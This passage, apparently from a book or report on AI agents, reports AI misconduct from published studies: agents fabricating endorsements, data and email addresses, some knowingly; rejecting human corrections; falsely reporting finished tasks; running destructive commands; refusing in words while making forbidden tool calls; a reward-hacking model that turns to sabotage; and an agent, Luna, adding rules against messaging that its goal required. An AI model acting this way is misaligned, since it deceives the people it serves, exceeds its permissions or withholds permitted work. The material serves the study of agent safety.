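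The appeal lists failure to generalise as a risk, because developers may train these behaviours out or the next generation of models may not show them. It also lists a risk concerning curation. The project hoped to publish selected conversations that encourage cooperation between people and AI, so that future models would train on them. A person's choice of transcripts can thus help form a later model's character, as Ayrey's did.

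### Cyborgism

Cyborgism, a 2023 proposal for speeding up AI safety research, had divided the labour more deliberately. Its proposers included janus, who wrote *Simulators* and took part in Act I. In a "cyborg", a person and a language model think through a problem together, but only the person's goals steer the work.

The proposal starts from the weaknesses of base models such as GPT-3, which did not pursue goals, lost track of long documents, had a weak grasp of facts outside the prompt, and produced output of wildly varying quality. Most developers regarded these as faults to repair. The cyborgists argued that each repair brings the model closer to an autonomous agent, which they considered dangerous, and that the same traits are useful if a person supplies the goals and the long-term plan. Variation helps someone who can throw away the failures, because only the best of many outputs has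 to be good.

Loom, an interface that janus built, has a model write several continuations from the same point and stores them as branches of a tree. The user follows one, asks for several more, and can return to any earlier point to try another route. janus describes generating from under five to more than 100 continuations at a branch point, and usually branching again within a paragraph. janus typed very little, sometimes half a sentence or a single word. The largest tree ran to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch to about 300, or 3% of the text.

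The authors acknowledged that the plan might not work, since most of the evidence was anecdotal and janus admitted that GPT-3 had given little direct help with safety research. They also acknowledged that it might advance the systems it was meant to avoid. Almost everything that makes a model more useful also makes it more able to act alone, and a record of people's choices in Loom would be tempting training data for a model that makes those choices itself. They worried most that researchers who build more powerful AI could adopt the same tools.

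One reader made the more basic objection that nobody knows how to tell whether the person remains in control of such a partnership. Another, who had worked in a similar way, described losing the barrier between his own thoughts and the generated text, and being hurt by things the characters said. Ayrey's experience partly supports these concerns. He chose the branches, but he also built tools that the character had asked for, and he told Agnew that he had come close to the edge of sanity a few times.

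Current models now depend less on a person for coherence, because they can keep to a goal for long stretches and use a real computer's output to correct themselves, as Claude Mythos Preview did for Anthropic's engineers. The person still decides which goal is worth pursuing, however capable the model is.

### The arithmetic of curation

Selection is powerful because rare outputs become easy to find when someone keeps asking. Suppose a trait, such as a threat or a good joke, appears in a fraction p of a model's outputs, and each output is an independent draw. The chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is

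P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a trait appears in 2% of outputs, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 18% in 10 samples, 64% in 50, and just over 95% in 149. In an afternoon, an operator can therefore find almost any behaviour that the model shows one time in fifty, and publish it as a single screenshot.

Choosing at many points in a row has a much larger effect. To pick one of 8 continuations is to choose among 2³ possibilities, so it supplies up to 3 bits of selection. If the operator does this at 20 points, the total is up to

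20 × log₂ 8 = 60 bits

That corresponds to 2⁶⁰, or about a billion billion, possible sequences of choices. By comparison, the choir secretary who kept one of three drafts supplied at most 1.6 bits. Sixty bits is also a maximum. An operator who chooses by rolling a die supplies no steering, and one who would have been equally happy with four of the eight options supplies one bit at each point instead of three.

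The effect on the text is easier to see with an example. Suppose that half of all continuations keep a story's narrator sinister and half let the mood lapse, and that the odds stay the same at every step. Without selection, the narrator stays sinister through 20 steps about once in a million runs. If the operator sees 8 continuations each time and always takes a sinister one when there is one, the chance is

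(1 − 0.5⁸)²⁰ ≈ 0.92

The operator has made a one-in-a-million story the expected result just by selecting passages. In practice the odds would not stay fixed, because each sinister passage makes the next more likely. An unselected run would therefore produce such a story more often than one time in a million, and the operator's early choices would matter more than later ones.

An operator can select only from what the model produces. If none of the 8 continuations has the desired trait, the operator must ask for more or write it in. janus also noticed that an operator could steer the text in almost any direction but could control only so much at once.

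### Reading a curated record

If the operator has not edited the words, a curated transcript is good evidence of what a model can write given that prompt and history. Horowitz and Andreessen's podcast gives an example. Horowitz at first suspected that Ayrey might be a comic genius writing the jokes himself. Ayrey sent both men background chat logs, which convinced Andreessen that the model really did write that way. The logs were reasonable evidence of who wrote the jokes, but to work out how many dull posts the model wrote for each funny one, the two men would have needed every draft, including the ones Ayrey threw away.

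The published rate of a trait can be very different from the model's own rate. If an operator publishes every output that has the 2% trait from the earlier example, but only one in fifty of the rest, about half of the published outputs will show the trait. A reader who assumes that these outputs are typical will overestimate the trait's frequency by a factor of 25.

Curation can also hide a trait. The LessWrong reconstruction found no mention of goatse in Truth Terminal's first weeks on X. The first came on 8 July, in reply to a question about "deep shitposts", and the theme kept recurring after that. The reconstruction compares this to a "sleeper agent", a model that conceals a trained behaviour until a trigger releases it. Chance or curation could also explain the delay. If 2% of the model's posts would have mentioned goatse, there would still be a 36% chance of seeing no mention in 50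 posts. Ayrey may also have passed over such posts at first. Once one was public, the model could read it and the delighted replies, which alone could have kept the theme going.

Ayrey's audience also seems to have acted as curators through its replies. He wrote that it put "evolutionary pressure" on the character. Followers rewarded some jokes with attention, traders rewarded some with money, and both fed back into what the model read. No single person chose how the character developed, so a complete list of Ayrey's decisions would not fully explain how it turned out.

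We need the discarded outputs as well as the published ones to distinguish the operator's influence from the model's. If we have only the posts that Ayrey published, a constant stream of crude jokes could mean that the model rarely wrote anything else, or that he rarely picked anything else. If we also have the rejected drafts, we can measure how often the model made such jokes in that set-up, and how much Ayrey's selection increased their share of the published posts. A Loom tree automatically keeps the branches that the user abandoned, while a screenshot of the final text does not include them.

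## What do agents do when left with a computer and the internet?

The AI Village, which the charity AI Digest has run every weekday since April 2025, is one of the longest public records of agents working with little supervision. Its agents have raised money, organised events and written blogs, but they have mostly worked slowly and have often overstated their success. Anyone can read the Village's chat logs, and researchers can obtain the full transcripts, whereas Andy Ayrey published only the Truth Terminal posts he selected. Binksmith acknowledges in *How the AI Village works* that the staff can write up only a fraction of the output, so the best-known incidents are still a selection.

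### The set-up

Each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access, a Google account with email, and a memory file. All the agents share a group chat. At every step, the scaffold shows the model its instructions, its memory, the latest chat, its own recent actions and a new screenshot.

After 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to choose what to save to its memory file. The agent then starts a new session with the updated file. When the file grows too long, the agent condenses it.

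The staff assign the agents open-ended goals, such as raising money for a charity, reducing global poverty or giving each other therapy, and each goal usually lasts one to four weeks. The project began with four agents that ran for two hours a day. AI Digest's timeline shows that the working day grew to three hours in July 2025 and four in October. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that 27 agents were running for eight hours a day by mid-2026.

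The agents work with very little direction. According to Binksmith's guide, written when more than 15 agents ran for 20 hours a week, the staff typically sent one message to start a goal and one to four more to steer it, or about five messages for 300 hours of agents' work. But an agent that wants to contact a stranger must first ask the staff, who approve the message only if it offers the recipient substantial value. On Feng's scale, the Village is close to level 5 for most of its work and at level 4 for outreach.

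### With people in the chat, and without them

In the early months, any viewer could write in the group chat. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, says the staff closed it to the public partway through a merchandise contest that ran from late June to mid-July 2025. (Binksmith's guide puts the open period at April to August.)

| Result | Period | Public chat | Agents and daily hours | What people contributed |
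|---|---|---|---|---|
| About $2,000 for charity | April–May 2025 | Open | 4 agents, 2 hours | Advice, distraction and donations |
| 23 people at an event in a park | May–June 2025 | Open | 4 agents, 2 hours | Help with planning, and a volunteer host |
| About $200 of merchandise sold | June–July 2025 | Closed partway through | 4 agents, 2 hours | Advice at first, and purchases |
| 39 participants in an experiment | September 2025 | Closed | 7 agents, 3 hours | Participation, and corrections from staff |
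| 98 subscribers to one agent's blog | November 2025 | Closed | About 10 agents, 4 hours | An audience |

People contributed a good deal to the park event. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how one viewer offered to phone a library that the agents wanted to use, then pointed out that they could book online. Others reminded the agents that they had no budget and coached them through CAPTCHAs. After the agents had gone 20 days without a venue, the staff told them to pick a park. A volunteer, Larissa Schiavo, read their interactive story aloud at the event. Viewers also wasted the agents' time, for example by asking for emails about budgies.

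After the chat closed, the agents had to work more independently, with mixed results. They recruited only 39 of the 126 participants the experiment needed, and they also left out the difference between conditions that it was supposed to test. The staff stepped in when the agents were about to mislead participants about payment and ethics board approval.

The two periods differ in too many ways to show what people add. The later agents were newer models, there were more of them, and they worked longer hours. Their goals were also different, and we can't sensibly compare 23 people in a park with 98 blog subscribers. The merchandise contest fell in both periods. People also remained involved after the chat closed. The Village's viewers were often the agents' customers and readers, so an unknown agent with the same skills might have sold nothing.

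The closest thing to a repeat came in 2026, when the agents again raised money for charity, this time with the chat closed. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports a total of $510, about a quarter of the earlier sum, although the agents were more capable and produced several websites, a quiz and a promotional video. Tekofsky mainly attributes the drop to fewer people being excited enough to follow along, partly because they could no longer join in and partly because an AI fundraiser was no longer new.

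The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, on the social networks for agents where they had just spent a week. Kozobarich adds that they had rules against contacting strangers and put more effort into proving their donation links were genuine than into reaching donors. The total therefore reflects the size of the audience more than the agents' skill at fundraising.

A fair test would run the same models on the same goal several times, with the chat open in half the runs. By late August 2026, the project had a main Village of 27 agents and a second Village of 11 that was open to people. Giving both the same goals and models would be a good start.

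### How a doubt disappears from memory

Many of the Village's failures began with the memory file. Within a session, an agent that notices a mismatch can check its action log. Kozobarich writes that after several summaries, often only the conclusion remains. An agent might write "I think the form is working, but I couldn't open it", and later shorten this to "the form works". It then starts the next session from that sentence and has no reason to check it.

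The clearest examples came from OpenAI's o3, which often made up a plausible substitute when it could not find the data it needed, then lost track of having done so. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a test in which the staff gave o3 an empty memory and asked it to make a Twitter account. It got stuck and proposed an invented username and password as placeholders. In another test, o3 had to build a personal website and made up a person, Alex Doe, to put on it. Placeholders are harmless as long as they are labelled as placeholders, but a later summary can drop the label.

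Compressing memory can also make a harmless note alarming. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that agents on a social network were repeating themselves, so it listed some threads to avoid. When it later compressed its memory, the list became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a more lasting version of the same problem. It often missed the buttons it was trying to click, recorded each miss as a fault in the software, and so started the next session expecting more faults. During the merchandise contest, it spent most of two weeks unable to list a product. It also became convinced that it was trapped and published a plea for help. The Village has only one copy of each model, with one memory, so Tekofsky says it's unclear whether a fresh copy would have behaved the same way.

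The agents know about these limits and write many notes for their successors, but they seldom read these notes. Kozobarich describes guides for new agents that nobody told them about, and lists of lessons that the agents later had to relearn. Agents can also search the Village's history, but an agent that has forgotten something may not know to look for it.

### The list of 93 people

False beliefs spread easily between agents that share a chat. While organising the park event, o3 referred to a nonexistent mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". The file's name made the list seem more real.

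All four agents spent four days trying to recover the contact list, although several people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the staff's helpdesk. The agents accepted that there was no list only after each had spent more than eight hours on the search.

Each agent's memory made the mistake harder to undo. An agent that had spent hours searching for the list would record that the group was searching for it, and four such records, all based on one invented claim, looked like four separate pieces of evidence. Kozobarich cites an experiment outside the Village in which agents heard other agents argue for false versions of checkable facts and later reported the false versions as their own memories.

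Sharing information helped in other cases. When the agents competed to complete the most games in a week, they announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those and scored higher. When the staff repeated the contest without a shared chat, the agents tended to stay with the first game they found. In the first contest, the agents benefited from the same habit of believing each other that had caused problems when o3 made something up.

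### How a rejection became an endorsement

In October 2025, the agents built a website that helped people check whether they qualified for benefits, as part of their goal of reducing global poverty. The Claude agents emailed charities about it, and only Heifer International replied, sending separate rejections to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Sonnet reasoned that Heifer must have read and reviewed the tool in order to decline it. It told the group that Heifer had "validated" the website and that this was "social proof". The claim then grew as the agents wrote to other organisations:

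- Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, and later that a senior director had tested it.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted it.
- Opus 4.1, which had its own rejection from Heifer in its memory, wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally.
- By the end, the agents were telling people that Heifer's teams used it to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

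Over two weeks, the four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, to charities about this tool or to journalists and podcasters about a puzzle game. Most contained false claims. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

Most of the agents described the game accurately at first, but after five to ten emails they began adding claims that teachers used it in class, invented testimonials and made-up user numbers. No misread rejection came first here, which suggests that repeated promotion was enough to produce the exaggeration by itself. Each email gave the agent another example of its own sales language to continue from, much as the conversations between two copies of Claude grew steadily more mystical.

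Truthfulness also varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each wrote seven emails. All of Gemini's were truthful, but some of GPT-5's included the false endorsements. Seven emails are too few to show what either model would have done after fifty.

The staff responded by telling the agents not to send unsolicited messages, and later introduced the approval step. Strangers had complained even about friendly messages. Downes (2026), in *AI Village*, mentions an email thanking Rob Pike for co-creating the programming language Go. It came from a goal of performing "acts of kindness", and Tekofsky reports that some recipients saw the thank-you emails as spam.

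### When people correct the agents

The agents usually accept a person's correction, but they are more likely to reject one that contradicts the group's own records. Kozobarich describes an incident in which the agents spent a day looking for a document they had imagined. When people told them it did not exist, they interpreted this as gaslighting and treated the long search in their logs as evidence that the document was real. Claude Opus 4.5 later wrote a history of the Village, in which it praised the agents for trusting their shared experience over "official pronouncements".

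Something similar happened in a game where the agents built software together while a secret saboteur tried to slip in references to eggs. The group voted out an agent that had stopped working properly. A staff member explained the next day that the fault was technical, but the agents let the vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that the expelled agent had falsely claimed technical problems.

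Hard evidence does not always settle these disputes. In the same game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was the saboteur, then denied saying so. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped message, but Sonnet kept denying it. Other agents could not find the message, and the agent that had first noticed it apologised for spreading unverified information.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's recovery in June 2026 went better. It had spent weeks convinced that a hostile opponent was sabotaging its computer. The year before, the staff had repaired its machine and talked to it until it improved. This time, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, they asked the other agents to help through the chat, with the option of taking over its computer. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) says that in one afternoon Gemini ran basic network tests that contradicted its theory, then formally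 withdrew it. Gemini could have run those tests at any time in the preceding weeks, so it must have lacked a reason to run them.

### How errors add up

Whether errors build up over a long run depends on how often the agent makes them and how often it corrects them. Suppose that in each session a true entry in its memory has a chance a of becoming false, and a false entry has a chance c of being put right. If fₜ is the share of entries that are false after t sessions, then

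fₜ₊₁ = fₜ(1 − c) + (1 − fₜ)a

and the share eventually settles at

f = a / (a + c)

If a is 1% and c is 20%, about 5% of the entries end up false. If c is also 1%, half of them do, even though the agent makes new errors at the same rate. These rates are invented, but they show how much harm dropping doubts from the notes can do. An agent is more likely to check a note marked "unconfirmed", so deleting that word lowers c.

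Errors can also build up quickly. If both rates are 1%, an agent that starts with an entirely accurate memory reaches 25% false entries after about 34 sessions. AI Digest's profile *Gemini 2.5 Pro* reports that the agent averaged 176 computer actions an hour. At that rate, 34 sessions of 40 actions each would take about two four-hour days. Errors can build up faster than the formula predicts, because one false entry can produce others, as the 93-person list did.

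A person who watches the run can raise c, provided the agents accept the correction. A task with checkable answers can also raise it. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 936 agents wrote research papers for twelve weeks on a shared server. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to debug or edit. Most of the experiments involved small language models, so an agent could check a result by running the code, which is much easier than checking a charity's opinion of a website. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected their own claims before publishing them, making 32 corrections in total.

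### Knowing when to stop

In the standard agent loop, the run ends when the model stops making tool calls. The Village's scaffold keeps calling the model until closing time, so an agent that has finished still has to produce something. We saw a similar effect in the conversations between copies of Claude, which reached their strangest stages only because the program kept them going.

The extra activity can be enormous. During the 2026 fundraiser, Claude Opus joined a blogging site for agents that had 37 writers, and wrote 187,270 of the site's 187,460 comments. An earlier plan for a scavenger hunt grew within five minutes into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors, QR codes and an analytics dashboard. Each addition made sense given the previous one, and the agents praised every suggestion.

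The project shrank to something the agents could attempt, a form where people could submit environmental data and photographs. The agents then spent two days unable to share a working link to the form, until a person found the right address.

Agents can also keep working on an old goal after they have been given a new one. *The best lack all conviction* describes the Village in late November 2025, when the goal was to write blogs. Most of the agents, apparently following o3, were still trying to repair code left over from October's poverty project. Claude Opus 4.5, which had joined only that week, concentrated on its blog and its readers. This may be partly because it didn't have months of notes about the old code, though it was also a newer model.

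Some agents instead stop too early. After several short sessions with technical trouble, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept promising to make progress, then quit 80 minutes before closing time. Others wound down because another agent had announced it was finishing for the day. The staff added an automatic reminder for idle agents, which fixes the idling but gives agents that have finished another reason to invent work.

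### Did the agents mean to deceive anyone?

In a November 2025 account of the emails, Tekofsky wrote that the staff had found no case where an agent stated an intention to lie and then did so. The staff later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases where an agent wrote that it would fabricate something and then did, for example by reporting a web address that did not exist or an action it had never taken.

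That is about one summary in 1,700, but it doesn't measure how often the agents said false things. Many summaries must concern steps such as clicking a button, where there is nothing to lie about, and most of the known falsehoods came without any stated intention to deceive. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented user numbers for the puzzle game, it reasoned only that it should include growth figures "to demonstrate relevance". Opus 4.1's memory contained both Heifer's rejection and the claim of social proof, with no sign that it had noticed the conflict.

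The 64 cases show that agents sometimes fabricate knowingly, in the sense that they write down the plan first, but we can't tell from these cases how often agents knowingly fabricate without writing it down. A false endorsement in an email misleads a charity just as much whether or not the agent planned it.

### What changed with newer models

Several of the worst habits faded during 2025. o3 had regularly abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets and had imagined that it owned a phone and controlled a budget. By the end of the year, Tekofsky had seen none of this from GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro kept working through setbacks that had made Gemini 2.5 Pro despair. Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 games in a chess tournament and made 18 exhibits for an online museum, compared with 8 of each for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

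Other failures were new. Gemini 3 Pro emptied an inbox by archiving every email at once. During the chess tournament, it seemed to imagine that a tired person was operating its computer and needed coffee. Late-2025 models also referred more often to being in a simulation or test, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret.

*AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*, written after OpenAI's August 2026 report on a security incident involving its own agents, describes more recent behaviour. Agents still interfered with each other's code, and some barely responded to the assigned goals. DeepSeek-V3.2 misled other agents more often than any other model in the Village, as far as the staff could detect. GPT-5.5 cheated at Wordle. But agents went along with each other less readily than before. When DeepSeek tried to impose an invented performance measure on the recovering Gemini, Claude Sonnet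 4.6 refused to take part.

Before autumn 2025, the agents were mostly too inept to reach strangers. Then they became good enough that the staff had to restrain them. By summer 2026, the GPT-5.6 models were restricting themselves more tightly than their instructions required. One of them, Luna, filled its memory with rules against messaging anyone, even though its assigned goal was to reach out to other agents. The memory file may have played the same part here as in the Heifer emails, although the behaviour looks like the opposite. In Luna's case, it may have turned a reasonable caution into a fixed rule.

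The post also says that no agent went out of bounds when given an impossible goal such as reducing global poverty, perhaps because the Village does not reward success. That is too generous, since the agents sent some of their false endorsements while pursuing that goal. However, they did not break into anything, and they had nothing to gain in training from a better result.

### People as the agent's hands

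For a second live event, in June 2026, the staff assigned Larissa Schiavo to help the agents from the start. She signed the venue's rental agreement, did the shopping, collected the printing and set up the room, while the agents wrote plans, websites and instructions for her. According to a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (AI Digest, 2026), more than 70 people said they would come and 15 did. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, one agent called it a knife, another a piece of cloth or a strap, and a third a blank white rectangle.

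In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs used this division of labour to run a small shop, in an experiment called Project Vend. A copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, managed the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves when it asked them to. They also secretly posed as its wholesalers, so its suppliers knew about the experiment.

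Claudius lost money by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid and by letting customers talk it into discount codes. One customer pointed out that a discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

The people who stocked the shelves did not stop Claudius from becoming confused about its situation either. It described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and objected when a real employee pointed this out. On 1 April, it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees reminded it that it was a language model, it recorded an imaginary meeting in its notes, in which Anthropic's security team explained the episode as an April Fools' joke. Claudius accepted this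 false explanation and went back to normal.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models had better tools for tracking stock and had to research costs before quoting a price. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Since the models and tools changed together, we can't say how much each contributed, but looking up costs provided a kind of check that memory alone had not.

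### Agents among strangers

The people who dealt with Claudius were mostly trying to buy snacks, though some enjoyed testing its limits. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira and colleagues, tested what happens when people try to cause trouble. The agents had lasting memory, email, shell access and accounts on the chat service Discord. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with them, some as ordinary users and some as attackers.

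The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed private information and ran destructive commands. In several cases, they reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not. One agent promised a stranger that it would protect a secret in an email. It had no tool for deleting the message, so it wiped its own local email set-up, but the message remained on the provider's server.

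The study deliberately looked for failures, so its 11 main cases give no idea of how common they are. They do show that an agent without an approving operator is not free of human influence. Anyone who can send it a message can supply part of its history, and the agent has to work out whose words should count. (On Moltbook, a social network for agents, outsiders face the related problem of working out whether a person is behind a post.)

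Some of the agents' successes were less secure than they looked. Kozobarich describes two agents that correctly rejected an attempt to trick them. Both had relied on the same evidence of a person's identity, but they treated their agreement as independent confirmation. If an attacker had taken over the account that supplied the evidence, both agents would have been wrong.

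## Does a model that refuses in conversation also refuse when it can act?

A model that refuses a request in conversation will often refuse it when it has tools too, but sometimes it will carry out much the same request. The gap between refusals in conversation and refusals with tools varies enormously between models, and some of it may come from how researchers word the requests and count the results. Several of the strongest models of 2026 will also say, when asked, that an action would harm a real person, but still take that action in the middle of a task.

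A model that can act has to refuse in what it does as well as in what it writes. Suppose a stranger writes to the choir and asks for a singer's home address. In a chat window, the model has no address book, so it can refuse simply by writing "I can't share that". When the model acts as Robin, the choir's simulated volunteer, and has access to the address book, it must also not make the call that opens it. A single reply can contain both the written refusal and the call, because a basic scaffold carries out calls without comparing them with the text around them. Someone who read only Robin's email would then see a polite refusal and miss the call.

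*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites a survey of 210 safety benchmarks. The great majority tested only the text a model produced, and none scored refusals and tool calls together.

### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three. In each set, one prompt is a plain chat request, one gives the model tools, and one adds both tools and pressure to comply. Half the sets are harmless. The other 384 sets ask for something harmful in finance, healthcare, education or law, such as opening a patient's record without authorisation.

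The study used 20 tools and defined one forbidden action for each. A small program inspected every tool call and marked the run unsafe if, for example, the call requested protected data or left out a required approval. The researchers recorded the calls without executing them.

Their main measure, conditioned divergence, is the share of requests refused in chat whose matched tool run was unsafe:

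Δ = (refused in chat and unsafe with tools) / (refused in chat)

In chat, Llama-3.1-70B refused about 292 of the 384 harmful requests (76%). When it had tools and no added pressure, it made an unsafe call on about 67 of those 292, a conditioned divergence of 23%. Across the five models in the study, this figure ranged from 10% to 52%.

We can also use the published rates to calculate how often requests that a model did not refuse in chat led to unsafe runs. Llama had about 111 unsafe runs in total. If 67 of them came from requests it had refused in chat, the other 44 came from the 92 it had not refused, a rate of 48%. The last column of this table gives this rate for every model.

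| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe with tools, if refused in chat | Unsafe with tools, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

In all five models, requests refused in chat were less likely to end in an unsafe call, so refusal seems to carry over in part. Llama was half as likely to make an unsafe call when it refused the same request in chat. For Qwen, the risk was similar whether or not it refused in chat, although it refused about as often as Llama.

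Command R made a tool call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so its low rate on harmful requests may come from using tools less in general rather than from refusing harmful tasks.

An explicit safety reminder in the system prompt lowered conditioned divergence in every model. The rate fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama, but Qwen's was still 39%, down from 63%. Added pressure from the user had less effect, raising the rate for Qwen and Mistral, leaving it unchanged for Llama and Command R, and slightly lowering it for Gemma.

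The two versions differ in wording as well as tool access. The tool prompts name specific tools and ask the model to use them, while the chat prompts never mention tools. A request to operate a named piece of software may look more routine than a bare request for someone's private records, even when the model can't use the software. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects, although elsewhere in the paper they call the failure intrinsic to the tool-call setting. A better test would also try the tool-style wording without any tools. It would need reworded chat prompts too, because rephrasing alone probably eliminates some refusals.

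The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. They have 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and came out in 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current frontier model would do.

### A refusal signal inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Earlier research by Arditi and colleagues had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction among these numbers. To find that direction, the researchers average the activations for harmful prompts and for benign ones, and subtract:

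r = (μ_harmful − μ_benign) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_benign‖

The refusal signal for a new prompt is how far its activations h point along this direction, h · r.

In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when the model had tools. In all five, a weak signal predicted unsafe calls. When an unsafe run and a safe run are picked at random, the unsafe one has the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance.

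Restoring the weak signal to its chat level prevented 24% of the unsafe calls in Qwen, 20% in Mistral, 34% in Command R and 13% in Llama, which suggests that the weak signal was not the whole cause. It prevented 90% in Gemma, but Gemma had made few unsafe calls. When an unsafe call was prevented, the model usually made no call rather than a safer one. At least 80% of the calls that the models still made were unsafe.

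Pushing the signal higher had a similar drawback. In Mistral and Llama, a push strong enough to remove nearly all the unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of the harmless ones. The signal seems to affect whether the model acts much more than which action it chooses. It could be useful for raising warnings in a monitoring system, but it is a poor way to block unsafe calls.

Llama's results are the clearest sign that something besides a weakened signal is involved, since its signal did not weaken measurably and it still made unsafe calls after refusing in chat. Its numbers need some caution because its unsafe rate was 29% in the main test but 61% on the prompts used for restoring the signal, a much larger difference than for any other model. It's also unclear that the direction represents refusal in every model, because removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often.

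### Refusing in words while making the call

Gupta and colleagues compared separate runs, but a model can also contradict itself within one run. In one of their examples, Gemma wrote that it could not retrieve a patient's record without a proper request, but included a call to retrieve it in the same reply. In another, it wrote that it had only simulated a call and would not execute it, but the scaffold could have executed the call. As with the imagined command line, the model wrongly described what was happening outside its text.

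Cartagena and Teixeira measured how often this happens in stronger models. In February 2026 they tested six recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, in six fields, including pharmaceuticals, law and computer infrastructure. They counted a gap when the model attempted a forbidden tool call but its final message refused the request and contained no private data.

Every model produced some such cases even when the system prompt told it to check whether each action was authorised. There were 219 in roughly 4,500 runs, or about 5%. Legal requests accounted for 108 of them, perhaps because talk of confidentiality and privilege readily triggers a refusal in words.

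The rate is much higher when measured as a share of refusals. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final message in 266 runs, and in 211 of those (79%) it had also attempted a forbidden call. Claude's share was 7%. With the cautious system prompt, the shares ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek.

In these runs, the tool calls come before the final message, so a model could look up some records, see that they are private, and then decline to pass them on. The runs therefore don't necessarily show a model refusing and then acting anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this, but add that 167 of the 219 cases involved exactly one forbidden call, which they consider hard to explain as exploration. However, a model that looked up records once and then declined to share them would also make exactly one call.

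A tool call that only reads data can still be a violation, even if the model then refuses to share what it read. A hospital would not excuse an employee who opened a patient's file without permission just because the employee kept quiet about it. If the call exports a document or changes a setting, a later refusal cannot undo it. In some cases, GPT-5.2 replaced sensitive details with "[REDACTED]" in its text while sending the actual details in the tool call.

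Claude did best overall. With an ordinary system prompt, it avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. Cartagena and Teixeira discount much of this lead because Claude made no tool call at all in 74% of runs, and when it did make calls, it was about as unsafe as the other models. That seems too harsh, because the models should have refused these requests, and making no call is often the right way to do so.

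Blocking the forbidden calls kept more private data out of the models' replies, but the models attempted those calls about as often as before, though the test could have missed a reduction smaller than about 10 percentage points. A model found out about the block only when a call failed, so the block couldn't deter its first attempt. In one run, Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it, but reasoned that the system's access controls would decide what was allowed and requested four production passwords and keys. The controls stopped it, but in a deployment without any, the same reasoning would have left nobody to decide whether the requests should be allowed.

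### How training can produce the split

A plausible explanation is that developers have mostly taught models to refuse in text, by rewarding written refusals that human raters approve of, and that this training carries over only partly to tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that text and tool calls depend on partly separate processes inside the model. Their results are consistent with this, but they measured only outputs, which can't show how the model produced them.

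Anthropic tested the role of training more directly in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by making a test pass without solving the problem. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it on real coding exercises where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to behave badly in ways nobody had trained it to, including trying to sabotage code.

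They then gave the model ordinary safety training based on chat-like prompts. Afterwards, it behaved well on chat-like tests but was still misaligned in agentic tasks. Anyone who had tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the safety training had worked. More varied safety training reduced the problem, which supports the view that models learn to behave well in the kinds of situations they are trained on.

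The experiment shows that training can produce a model that behaves well in one setting but pursues bad aims in another. It doesn't show how often normal training does this, because the researchers deliberately taught the model about cheating and chose exercises that rewarded it. The finding is in some tension with the view of Marks and colleagues that a single Assistant character explains most of what an AI product does. They could reply that one character can behave differently at work and in conversation, as people do, but their view would then be less useful for predicting what an agent will do from how it talks.

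### The UK AISI incident

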